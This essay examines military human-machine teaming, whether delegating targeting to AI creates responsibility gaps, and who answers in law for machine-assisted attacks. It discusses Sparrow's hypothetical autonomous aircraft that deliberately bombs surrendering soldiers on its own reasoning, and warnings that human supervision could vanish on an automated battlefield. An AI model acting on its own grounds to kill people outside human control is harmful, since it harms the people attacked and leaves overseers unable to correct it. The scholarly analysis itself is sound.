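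Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect software to do the thinking in many teams and people to do the physical work, rather than the reverse. They compare these teams to the minotaur, which had a bull's head on a man's body. One of their examples is Amazon's warehouses, where algorithms decide what workers should fetch and from where. The workers couldn't find the goods by themselves, because the algorithms assign each item to wherever it will be quickest to collect.

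Sparrow and Henschke expect minotaurs, teams in which machines direct people, mainly on land and at sea. Software has advanced faster than robotics, so machines can often choose targets before they can handle objects. For example, software can find, track and rank targets for an artillery gun, but people still have to tow the gun, set it up and load it. On warships, software can plan routes and run air defences, but people still have to load weapons and service engines. Aerial drones don't have to cope with mud or rubble, and Sparrow and Henschke think their success has misled people about other kinds of warfare. The prediction depends on robots continuing to lag behind software.

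A machine could replace soldiers' thinking without anyone ordering them to obey it. Suppose a headset warns an infantry squad about a gunman behind a wall, using drone video that the squad can't see. Ignoring the warning could get someone killed, so after enough correct warnings the soldiers start treating them as orders.

C-RAM is an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. A person has to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. Scharre considers the system a prime example of a centaur, but Sparrow and Henschke suspect that it is a minotaur because the operator is unlikely to overrule the machine. However, operators may rarely overrule the machine because it is rarely wrong. To find out whether the operator is in charge, testers would have to show operators wrong recommendations and count how many they reject.

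Whether a team is a centaur or a minotaur also depends on where one draws its boundary, as Sparrow and Henschke acknowledge. A squad that takes its tasks from software is a minotaur, but if an officer sets the software's objectives, the officer, software and squad together are a centaur. Soldiers who load guns have always carried out somebody else's thinking. Unlike software, a human superior can give reasons for an order, though soldiers often have to obey without hearing them.

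Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, predicts that machines will replace people entirely in the most decisive early battles. Lacey expects AI to match people at every mental task by 2035 at the latest, after which any force that keeps people in or on the loop will lose. Yet Lacey wants officers to study war more deeply, because they will still have to state what they intend. People would therefore still set the purpose of the fighting, but this would settle few of the thousands of choices that follow.

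### Teams that think differently

RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, a commentary by Peter Layton, suggests that how people and machines interact may matter more than whether the person leads (a centaur) or the machine does (a minotaur). Layton argues that together they form a new kind of actor, which reasons differently from people alone. Because software works with what it can count, such teams drift towards aims they can measure. They are therefore likely to prefer positional warfare, which wears the enemy down from favourable ground, over manoeuvre warfare, which tries to break the enemy's will.

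In the same 2019 issue of PLA Daily as Ma's article, Zhang Xuehui gives an example of a judgement that is hard to quantify. In 1950, Lei Yingfu and other Chinese analysts predicted that American forces might land at Incheon in Korea. They combined calculations about the forces with an assessment of General Douglas MacArthur's appetite for risk. Zhang doubts that computer simulation alone could have reached that conclusion. Current language models can also discuss a general's character, so the difference between what people and machines can assess is less clear than Zhang and Layton suggest.

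Layton's wartime evidence is thin. The front in Ukraine became more static in 2023, when Ukrainian forces were using DELTA more widely, but Layton calls a connection "conceivable, but unprovable". Minefields are a simpler explanation. In Gaza, Layton suggests, foot soldiers came to dominate the attack lists because they were easier to find than senior commanders. But armies fixated on numbers before they had AI. US commanders in Vietnam, for example, measured progress by counting enemy dead. The software may be strengthening an old habit. Even so, a tool that changes what its users aim for does more than carry out their purposes, which is a problem for the argument that weapons extend human thinking.

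*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) treats agency, the ability to make choices and act, as shared by people and machines through their interaction. How much room is left for human choice depends on how people use the machine. One officer might use software to collect scattered reports, while another asks it to recommend a course of action. Both approve the final plan, but the first has made many more of the choices in it. Programmers also play a part, because they build their choices and values into the system.

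Bode criticises the common advice to give people and machines the tasks that each does best. Handing over a task changes the remaining work, and an operator may end up watching a screen for hours, which people do badly. Bode's account describes real systems better than the image of a person holding a tool does. But nearly every military system spreads agency across people and machines, so a commander still needs a way to tell whether a particular system leaves enough room for human thought.

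### A test for each function

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, point out that a system with some autonomous functions isn't necessarily autonomous as a whole. Whether a weapon extends or replaces human thinking is also easier to judge one function at a time. A function extends its user's thinking if the user could have endorsed the grounds on which it works and can revise them, and replaces that thinking if neither is true.

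"Grounds" here means whatever leads the function to its result, such as a matching radar signal or a pattern in phone records. Users could have endorsed the grounds only if they had a real chance to learn what they were and reject them, so it is not enough that somebody pressed "approve".

Some functions meet only half of the test. Planners can know and accept the Harpy's list of signals, but they can't revise it after launch, so the Harpy extends their thinking only while the situation stays roughly as they expected. Conversely, an officer who can delete a name from a list has little basis for doing so if they can't learn why it is there.

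Learned target recognition is hard to classify as extending or replacing human thinking because nobody writes down the criteria it uses. Suppose engineers train a program on 10,000 pictures, half of which show missile launchers. The engineers choose the pictures and the labels, and the program finds features that separate the two groups. If most of the launchers were standing on sand, the program may have learned partly to recognise sand. No commander would accept sand as a reason to attack, but a commander who sees only the label "launcher" and a confidence score can't tell that the program relied on it.

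Liu's argument doesn't solve this problem. People took and labelled the pictures, but nobody thought that sand was a sign of a launcher. AlphaZero, a program mentioned in the Chinese articles Takagi read, is a more extreme case. People gave it the rules of Go and the goal, but they didn't supply the reasons for its moves, because it learned by playing against itself without studying any human games.

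People can't always state their grounds either. An experienced spotter may recognise a launcher at a glance without being able to explain how. But a spotter who is warned about decoys can start looking for them at once, while the software may need new pictures and retraining. Testing makes up for some of this, since a commander can reasonably rely on a program that found 95 of 100 launchers in similar terrain with few false alarms. The commander is then endorsing the program's record instead of its grounds, and the record may not hold elsewhere.

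The same program can extend human thinking in one use and replace it in another. When it draws a box around an object in a video, an analyst with time to study the picture can form an independent judgement and overrule the program. When it guides a munition that dives without sending back an image, it replaces human judgement about what the object is, although people have still chosen the area and the type of target.

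People can't revise a very fast weapon's grounds for firing during an attack, but they may be able to do so beforehand. If a missile flies at 300 metres a second and a ship's gun can hit it from 1,500 metres away, the gun has five seconds to destroy it, which is too little time for anyone to weigh evidence. But the crew can know in advance that the gun fires at small, fast objects heading for the ship, accept those grounds, and turn off automatic fire when friendly aircraft are due. The gun then extends the crew's thinking, even though they can't follow each shot.

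Xu and Yang (2020), in *管控好智能化风险* ("Keeping the risks of intelligentisation under control"), imagine a fully automated battlefield where, as soon as war starts, AI picks targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers and designs the strikes. They warn that human supervision could weaken greatly or disappear at every level from tactics to strategy. If both sides had such systems, each system would react to the other's moves in ways that nobody had approved. Commanders would have no time to revise anything, so the software would have replaced their thinking about how to fight.

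Sometimes, though, the only reason people can't keep up is that there are too few of them. Lacey reports that Maven helped US forces carry out more than 13,000 strikes in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If comparing each target with recent images took half an hour, checking them all would take about 170 hours of work a day, which 22 analysts could do in eight-hour shifts. Checking the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 63 analysts.

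## Does delegation reduce moral responsibility or move it?

If software has replaced an officer's thinking about a target, the officer seems to have an excuse when the target turns out to be wrong. Responsibility may then belong to someone else, such as the engineer who trained the software or the general who ordered its use, or it may belong to nobody. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no person meets the conditions for responsibility.

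As Matthias (2004) uses the term in *The responsibility gap*, responsibility means that other people can fairly ask someone to explain their intentions and beliefs, or can fairly resent, blame or praise that person. Having helped to cause something is not enough. A surgeon whose patient dies after a well-judged operation, for example, owes the family an explanation but doesn't deserve blame. Whether a court could convict anyone is a separate question.

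### The argument for a gap

Matthias starts with ordinary machines, whose manufacturers pass control to the user through the operating instructions. Responsibility goes with control. People who burn down their house by using a candle normally are responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Occasionally nobody is responsible. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society absorbs the loss.

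Now suppose the rover learns to choose its route from stored pictures of the ground it has crossed and records of how hard the crossing was. If it falls into a hole, the technician gave no command that caused the fall. The programmer correctly applied a sound method, and the rover relied on data it collected on Mars. Matthias expects more cases like this, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. He doesn't propose giving up such machines, which he thinks society can't do without.

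The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who later helped to develop the idea of minotaur teams, applied the problem to war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It makes no error of identification. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, and a person who acted on them would face a war crimes charge. Put together, the two papers give this argument:

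1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. A weapon that learns can act in ways that nobody controlled or could have foreseen.
3. The programmers aren't responsible, provided that they worked carefully and disclosed the weapon's limits.
4. The commander isn't responsible, because the weapon chose the target.
5. The machine isn't responsible, because nobody can punish it.
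6. So nobody is responsible.
7. Fighting justly requires that somebody can be responsible for the deaths, so using such weapons is wrong.

Sparrow argues that punishment requires suffering, and he doubts that a machine would suffer if people damaged it or switched it off. If it could suffer, it would matter morally as much as a soldier does, and sending it into battle in a soldier's place would no longer spare anyone. He also argues that respect for the enemy requires someone to be answerable for killing them. Killing people without anybody being answerable treats them "like vermin", he writes, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

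Sparrow accepted that the weapons of 2007 were still morally similar to artillery, whose shells sometimes land in the wrong place. Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. A force can freeze a weapon's software before fielding it, which makes the weapon easier to test. So the full argument applies to few weapons, if any, in use today. But Sparrow saw that a version of it still applies when a human approves the attack. If a pilot fires because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile, someone still has to answer for the marking.

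### The commander who takes the risk

Several critics dispute step 4, which excuses the commander. Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can act for themselves but don't fully understand what they are doing. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use the comparison against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Likewise, someone who gives a learner the car keys and lets them drive off alone is responsible if the learner crashes.

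This argument is convincing when the weapon was unfit for its task, but less so when the commander had good reason to trust it. Other philosophers therefore argue that commanders control the risk even if they don't control the particular attack. A commander who sends a munition to search a valley doesn't determine whether it hits a given truck, but it would hit nothing without the order. These philosophers compare the commander to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. Nobody would excuse the killer for having no control over which captive died.

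Commanders usually have better intentions than that, so these philosophers add a mountain rescue. A leader who knows the danger sends rangers to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The leader has to answer for the decision to try, even if it was the right one. On this view, requiring foresight also does little to prevent us from holding commanders responsible, since every commander knows that weapons make mistakes.

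Sparrow answers that the artillery comparison fits only a weapon that is merely unpredictable. He argues that the more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choices. His objection would be serious if a machine had ends of its own, but a weapon that mistakes a hoe for a rifle isn't pursuing any. Matthias also anticipated the appeal to risk, writing that a statistical fact about a machine's performance doesn't guarantee against error and so doesn't help to assign responsibility.

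Luck is a harder problem for this reply. Suppose 100 commanders each launch the same munition, with the same 1% risk of hitting civilians, and one munition kills a family. If the commanders are responsible only for the risk, the one whose munition killed the family is no more responsible than the other 99. But the relatives want somebody to answer for the deaths. Drunk driving raises the same problem, since two equally drunk drivers may differ only in whether a child was crossing the road. People disagree about whether the unlucky driver deserves more blame, but hardly anyone concludes that nobody is responsible.

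The reply also works only if the commander knew roughly how high the risk was. If the test report gave a risk of 1% and the true figure in that terrain was 10%, the people who produced or approved the report are responsible for much of the difference.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, dispute step 1, the claim that responsibility requires control. They propose a "blank check": a president or general would accept responsibility in advance for whatever the autonomous weapons do, as a condition of holding office. A ship's captain already answers for the crew's conduct, even when nothing the captain did led to it. Blaming an official at random would be scapegoating, but Champagne and Tonkens think it isn't scapegoating if the official gave informed and voluntary consent. If no one will sign, they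 argue, the force shouldn't use the weapons. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign.

Consent can settle who is punished for a harm without settling who did wrong. If a woman agrees to serve her brother's prison sentence, the court may have someone to lock up, but she hasn't committed his crime. Champagne and Tonkens expect a version of this objection and answer that people needn't assume responsibility requires a causal link. But their own cases seem to count against them. A president who signs an acceptance of responsibility and then orders the weapons into battle has helped cause the deaths, and the order is a better ground for blame than the signature.

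The proposal is still useful as a rule for institutions, because it identifies who will be responsible before anything goes wrong and gives that person a motive to be careful. But someone has to enforce it. The president's authority over the armed forces was never in doubt after the Minab school strike, yet months later the administration had not directly accepted blame.

Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that punishing a machine without feelings would be pointless. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this. Engineers can correct a faulty program, whether or not anyone calls this punishment. But as Champagne and Tonkens point out about a similar proposal, a correction prevents another killing without making anyone answer for the first.

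### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Simpson and Müller also dispute step 7. They think some deaths may be nobody's fault and that using the weapon can still be right. They draw an analogy with a bridge. The engineer has to build it to the required strength, an official has to inspect it, and drivers have to respect the weight limit. If a driver takes a seven-tonne truck over a bridge marked for five tonnes and it collapses, the driver is responsible. But if everyone does their job and the bridge falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make every bridge that strong could do more good elsewhere.

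They call the required standard a tolerance level. It might permit a weapon one attack on a civilian for every 100 attacks on combatants. Regulators would have to set the level, engineers to meet it, and commanders to use the weapon only in the conditions it was built for. Anyone who failed in their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. No one would be to blame for the errors of a weapon that met the standard, though someone might owe compensation, as a drug company might for a rare side effect.

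Fewer total deaths wouldn't be enough to justify the weapon. Simpson and Müller borrow an example in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another reduces expected deaths to 11 but raises the risk for one million people fivefold, to 1 in 100,000. They reject the second policy as unfair to that million. Similarly, they argue that autonomous weapons must reduce the risk to the enemy's civilians in particular, to below what an all-human force would impose and as far as technology allows.

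A more accurate weapon can still leave civilians worse off if it leads a force to attack more often. Suppose piloted aircraft would make 100 attacks in a campaign and hit civilians by mistake in 4 of them. Autonomous munitions halve the error rate to 2%, but because they are cheap, the force makes 300 attacks and hits civilians in 6. Tests can measure the error rate, but the number of attacks depends on what commanders do once they have the weapon.

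Sparrow could also object that a low risk doesn't show respect for the person who dies. Simpson and Müller expect people to get used to such weapons, as they did to artillery and self-checkout machines. People may stop objecting because the weapons have become familiar, but that doesn't show they were wrong to object. The better point in Simpson and Müller's favour is that a civilian with a real choice would probably take the lower risk of death.

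### Too much blame, or too little

Even when somebody is responsible, the blame can fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for one way this happens. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they could hardly control, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public accounts focused on pilot error, although years of automated flying had given pilots less practice at taking over.

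Military rules can also shift responsibility to the operator. According to Champagne and Tonkens, the US armed forces certify all equipment in the field as fit for service, which leaves the operator with sole responsibility and the manufacturer with none. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) warns of misplaced responsibility in discussing autonomous weapon systems (AWS), and stresses that armed forces mostly use AI in teams with people. Such a team always includes a person whom others can blame. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown avoided placing responsibility only on the Patriot crew by also examining the system and the crew's training.

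An operator isn't innocent just because other people also made mistakes. The officers who said they approved Lavender's names in 20 seconds each could perhaps have read more of the files or refused to go on. An operator is a moral crumple zone only when the blame is out of proportion to what they could have known and done.

Blame can also be spread across so many people that no one bears it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. When dozens of people contribute to a decision, each can say, often truthfully, that their part was small and that the harm would not have happened without the others. Complex technology makes this worse because it makes it harder to reconstruct what went wrong, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains.

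But a small part in the process can make a large difference to the result. Suppose a headquarters has 320 mistaken targets on its lists and five people check each one independently. If every check catches half of the mistakes that reach it, 10 get through. If one person skips the check, 20 get through. That person had only a fifth of the checking to do, but skipping it doubled the number of wrongful attacks. So it's a mistake to assume that each person becomes less responsible as more people take part.

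*The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024) takes a more hopeful view of long chains, treating each person and decision in them as a place where accountability can apply or fail to apply. Better records would help, and *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Hawaii, argues that software can preserve what information people considered and which options they rejected much more objectively than human memory does. But such logs may contain every click by the officer at the screen and nothing about a budget meeting two years earlier. An investigator who relied on them could put too much blame on the officer, which would reinforce the crumple zone.

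### A munition and five farmers

An invented case shows how the blame might be shared. At 2 a.m., a commander launches a loitering munition over a valley that enemy soldiers have been crossing on foot. For six hours, it may attack armed groups anywhere in a 40-square-kilometre area without human approval. A supervisor receives its video and can call off an attack. At 6:30, soon after sunrise, the munition detects five people walking in a line with long objects on their shoulders. They are farmers carrying hoes, and the munition kills three of them.

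The designer had trained the recognition program on thousands of pictures, but few showed people with farm tools. The tester ran 200 trials on a desert range without a wrong attack, and warned in the report that nobody had tried the weapon on farmland. A procurement officer cancelled a farmland trial to save four months, then sent combat units a one-page summary that gave the perfect score and left out the warning. The supervisor was watching six munitions and had four seconds to stop this one.

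| Person | What they knew | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | The pictures showed few people with tools | That the program took hoes for rifles, by trying it on such pictures | The training pictures |
| Tester | The trials covered only desert | Little more without a farmland trial | The force of the warning |
| Procurement officer | The warning, and that no farmland trial had taken place | How many units would fight on farmland | The trial and the summary |
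| Commander | The summary, and that people farmed the valley | That the weapon was untested there, by asking | The area, the hours and the choice of weapon |
| Supervisor | That the munition had found five people | That they were farmers, with more time and a clearer picture | The dive, within four seconds |

The supervisor is the easiest person to blame but deserves the least blame. The supervisor would deserve more if they'd had a minute to look and the picture had clearly shown hoes.

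The tester mostly did the job properly, but 200 clean trials are weaker evidence than they seem. A weapon that wrongly attacked people in 1.5% of cases would still get through 200 trials without a mistake about one time in 20, and that calculation applies only to places like the test range. The designer bears more responsibility, because he or she could easily have tried the program on pictures of farmers. Sparrow argues that makers who disclose a weapon's limits pass responsibility on to the people who use it, but here the users never received the warning.

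Responsibility stayed with the procurement officer, who knew about the danger and could have reduced it by adding a sentence to the summary. Saving four months may have been reasonable in wartime, but hiding the resulting danger from the units was not.

The commander can fairly claim to have been misled about the weapon, but didn't need to understand image recognition to know that farmers in the valley start work early. Ending the search at 5:30 would have shortened it by two and a half hours and saved three lives. Most of the blame therefore belongs to the commander, for the search hours, and to the procurement officer, for the summary. Delegation has moved responsibility from the person at the screen to people who acted hours or years earlier, and there is no obvious gap where nobody is responsible.

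Suppose everyone had done better. The force tested the weapon on farmland and found that it made fewer mistakes than foot patrols. The commander ended the search before dawn. But an irrigation channel burst at 3 a.m., and the weapon killed the farmers who went out with their hoes to repair it. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for these deaths, as Simpson and Müller would allow. The commander can still explain the decision to the families and apologise.

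A frightened soldier on patrol might also have shot the farmers without deserving much blame, but he could tell the families what he saw and why he fired. With the munition, no person judged that these five were soldiers, and the people responsible for its use can explain only why they trusted it. In this limited respect, delegation reduces responsibility, because no one can give the families one of the answers they might want.

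### Feeling responsible

People can feel more or less responsible than they are. A train driver may feel terrible guilt about a person who jumped onto the track, while a procurement officer who is partly responsible for a death may feel none. Experiments can measure these feelings, but they can't determine how responsible someone is.

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino and colleagues (2025) had military cadets play drone operators on a battlefield. The cadets decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They made these decisions without AI support, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. The cadets also reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one, so the effect wasn't limited to an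 AI that urged them to attack.

Salatino and colleagues also studied the cadets' implicit sense of agency, the feeling of causing an event, which researchers usually infer from how people perceive time rather than from what they say. This indirect measure gave a different result, with a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult situations. The two results are compatible, since someone can feel strongly that they pressed the button and still believe that the decision was partly the machine's. But the study is better evidence about what cadets say about their responsibility than about a general numbing.

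The cadets may have been partly right to feel less responsible, if the advice shaped their choices. But the software can't take over the share of responsibility they gave up, so the total felt responsibility falls unless designers and commanders feel correspondingly more. The study didn't look at either group.

People may also use machines to feel less responsible. In an experiment in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided money between themselves and a recipient and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less. More generous types were more likely to involve the AI, so the difference is not explained by selfish people choosing it more often. Behaving selfishly in person may have bothered the generous types more. People who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to use it.

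Scientific American reports similar results from a 2025 study in Nature, in which thousands of participants cheated more when they delegated a task to AI, especially when they could give instructions that didn't explicitly ask for cheating. A commander who tells staff to "maximise" the number of targets, without telling them to accept weaker evidence, might be doing something comparable. But the participants risked no lives and had no military superiors, and earlier research found that delegating to other people also makes wrongdoing feel less serious. The experiments therefore show a temptation that comes with delegation, which AI may strengthen.

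Delegation can also shift how outsiders assign blame. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany read a version of Sparrow's story in which a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory and its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, others that it was an AI system. Participants were quite willing to hold the AI morally responsible and partly excused the people involved with it. If the public reacted that way to the deaths in the valley, the commander and the procurement officer would face fewer questions, even though they would have had the same knowledge and control.

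## Who answers in law for a machine-assisted attack?

Unlike the participants in that study, a court can't blame the AI. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries only people, and the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, binds states and people. When a machine-assisted attack kills civilians, the possible defendants are the officer who approved it, that officer's commanders, the state and, in some civil courts, the company that made the machine.

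Suppose a targeting program recommends a strike on a building that a military database lists as an army depot. The entry is six years old, and a clothing workshop has since replaced the depot. An officer looks at the entry and the program's confidence score and approves the strike without asking for a recent image, which would have taken ten minutes to get. The missile hits the building it was aimed at and kills 20 workers.

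### The duty to check

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the duties of those who plan or decide on an attack. They must "do everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, and take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States hasn't joined the Protocol, but its own rules also require feasible precautions.

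What is feasible depends on the circumstances. If a rocket launcher is about to fire, ten minutes may be too long to wait for an image. A depot will stay where it is, so the officer would struggle to justify attacking it without waiting.

Courts judge such decisions by asking what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, a study for the Danish defence ministry (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), traces this standard to the trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic. He destroyed much of northern Norway in 1944 because he thought Soviet troops were close behind him. They weren't, but a tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of the charge over this destruction because he had made an honest judgement based on what he knew.

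The standard doesn't excuse officers who avoid learning more. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" would have expected after making "reasonable use of the information available". An officer who could have had a new image in ten minutes can't easily defend an attack by saying he hadn't seen one.

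What the standard requires is less clear when nobody can see the grounds for a recommendation. Trabucco and Larsen point out that a commander may not be able to find out how a program produced a recommendation or confirm that it worked as intended. A reasonable commander needs some grounds for trusting the program, such as good test results in similar conditions, but doesn't have to understand the code, just as a commander who relies on radar needn't be an engineer. Trabucco and Larsen therefore want Danish commanders to be told how their software was trained and tested and what its risks are. They also argue that a commander has a duty to disregard a program that keeps making errors, even if higher headquarters has ordered its use.

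An opaque program also doesn't excuse people from checking what they can see. The officer could have read the date on the database entry even without being able to inspect the program's reasoning.

The standard may shift as the software spreads. If every headquarters approves recommendations after a glance, a defence lawyer can argue that a reasonable commander does the same. Trabucco and Larsen also say the opposite could happen, with better technology leading people to expect more certainty and making some commanders too cautious.

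### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Failing to check a target can break Article 57 without being a war crime. The ICC can normally convict people only if they acted with "intent and knowledge", as Article 30 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, requires. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, examines how this rule applies to someone who trusted a machine too much.

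The obvious charge is intentionally attacking civilians. A prosecutor would have to prove that the officer directed the attack, that civilians were its object and that the officer intended them to be. An officer who believed the building was a depot did not intend to attack civilians. An honest mistake about the facts defeats the charge even if it was unreasonable, though judges may doubt that a very unreasonable mistake was honest.

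A charge of causing excessive civilian harm would be no easier to prove. Coco explains that the prosecutor would have to show that the officer had actually weighed the expected harm against the military advantage and judged it excessive. An officer who expected the depot to be empty would not have made that judgement.

If an alert had warned the officer that nobody had checked the entry for six years, the failure to get an image would be much harder to defend under Article 57. The criminal case would depend on whether recklessness (foreseeing a possible harm and going ahead anyway) is enough.

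Lawyers and courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The Red Cross's commentary on Additional Protocol I treats it as enough, and the Yugoslavia tribunal took the same view. But in the 2009 case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, ICC judges read Article 30 of the court's statute as requiring something close to certainty. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the court confirmed this narrow reading in the later case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga.

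On the narrow reading, the alert probably wouldn't be enough to convict the officer. It shows that the data are old, not that civilians are inside. If one in 20 entries of that age is wrong, the officer knew of a 5% risk, which is far from certainty. A court that accepts recklessness could convict, but the prosecutor would have to show that the officer understood and accepted the risk. An officer who saw the same alert on hundreds of files and dismissed it out of habit could say the danger never came to mind. Coco thinks automation bias could defeat even a charge of recklessness in this way.

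The table shows the likely results under three legal standards, including for an officer who had seen a recent image of the workshop.

| What the prosecutor must prove | No warning | Warned that the data were old | Had seen that the building was a workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge | No conviction | Probably no conviction | Conviction likely |
| Recklessness | No conviction, unless something else had raised doubts | Conviction possible if the officer understood the risk | Conviction likely |
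| Negligence | Conviction possible if a reasonable officer would have noticed the date | Conviction likely | Conviction likely |

The legal scholar Tim McFarland has suggested widening the narrow reading of "knowledge" to include wilful blindness. People are wilfully blind when they realise that something is very probably true but avoid confirming it so that they can deny having known. This would cover an officer who refused to order an image for fear of what it would show. But Coco notes that no ICC ruling has adopted the idea, and that a prosecutor might still be unable to prove an intention to attack civilians.

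One argument for keeping the threshold high is that nearly every attack carries some known risk to civilians, so a loose standard of recklessness could turn lawful decisions into crimes. Courts would have to rely largely on the word "unjustified" to distinguish an officer who ignored an alert from one who had no time to act on it.

The ICC also normally has jurisdiction only if the crime took place in a member state or the accused is a citizen of one. The United States, Russia, China, Israel and Iran aren't members, so the court would normally have no jurisdiction over an American strike in Iran.

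National courts can apply lower standards. An American court-martial, for example, can convict a soldier of dereliction of duty through neglect. In practice, armed forces often choose milder penalties. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. US Central Command found that some of its personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but did not find that they had committed a war crime, because they hadn't known the building was a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative punishments, and none faced criminal charges.

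Coco suggests that lawmakers consider a war crime of negligence, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. Some studies have found that people rely on machines less blindly when they have to answer for their decisions, though other research has found otherwise. But such a law would be easiest to apply to the officer at the screen, and it could miss whoever left the database out of date or decided how many targets the officer had to approve in a day.

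### When the crime is a subordinate's

Prosecutors can also charge commanders under the doctrine of command responsibility. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his or her effective control if the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Prosecutors can rely on showing that the commander "should have known" about the crimes, which is easier than proving that the commander knew.

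But a commander is liable only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the officer who approved the strike made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the general to prevent. The lower standard for the general therefore doesn't help the prosecutor, even if the general knew that officers were approving targets without checking them.

The rule fits an autonomous weapon even worse. Most lawyers think a subordinate has to be a person, and a weapon can't form the intent that a crime requires. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that "crime" here could mean any forbidden act, whatever the state of mind behind it. Coco finds this appealing but says courts haven't adopted it. Buchan and Tsagourias's reading would also turn command responsibility into something closer to an offence of poor supervision, which may be sensible but isn't clearly what Article 28 sets out.

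A general can still be guilty because of his or her own orders. A general who knew that the building was a workshop and ordered the attack anyway could be guilty even if no subordinate was. A general who only told staff to work faster would be much harder to convict.

### The state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if they exceed their orders, and it owes reparation if they break international law. State responsibility doesn't require a guilty individual or proof of what a particular officer was thinking.

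This suits mistakes that many people share. In the workshop case, one analyst may have noticed the sewing machines but could not edit the database, while the officer could have stopped the strike but never saw the analyst's note. Perhaps neither knew enough to be guilty of a crime. But the state had the information and the means to use it, so its forces probably failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

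Legal responsibility still requires a breach of the law. If the workshop had moved in the night before and the staff had made every check they reasonably could, the attack might have been lawful despite the deaths.

The larger weakness is enforcement. Foreign states are usually immune from lawsuits by victims' families, and the International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the victims' families were compensated only because Iran took the United States to that court. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

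*War Torts*, an article by the American law professor Rebecca Crootof, proposes that states answer for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. That would give states a financial reason to field safer weapons, but victims would still need a court or commission with jurisdiction over the state.

### The makers

The families might also try to sue the company that made the targeting program. In the United States, the government keeps its immunity from claims arising from combat in wartime, and its contractors have long argued that they should share it.

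The main precedent concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, but the government's contract had required that design. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that federal law could block such a claim. A manufacturer is protected if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the manufacturer disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

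The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* narrowed that protection for contractors. In 2016 a Taliban operative working under a Fluor contract set off a bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. It killed five people and permanently disabled Winston Hencely, an American soldier who had confronted him. The Army concluded that poor supervision by Fluor was the main contributing factor. A lower court blocked Hencely's suit against the company because it arose from combat activities under military command. In April 2026 the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, ruling that a contractor is protected only for conduct the government ordered or authorised.

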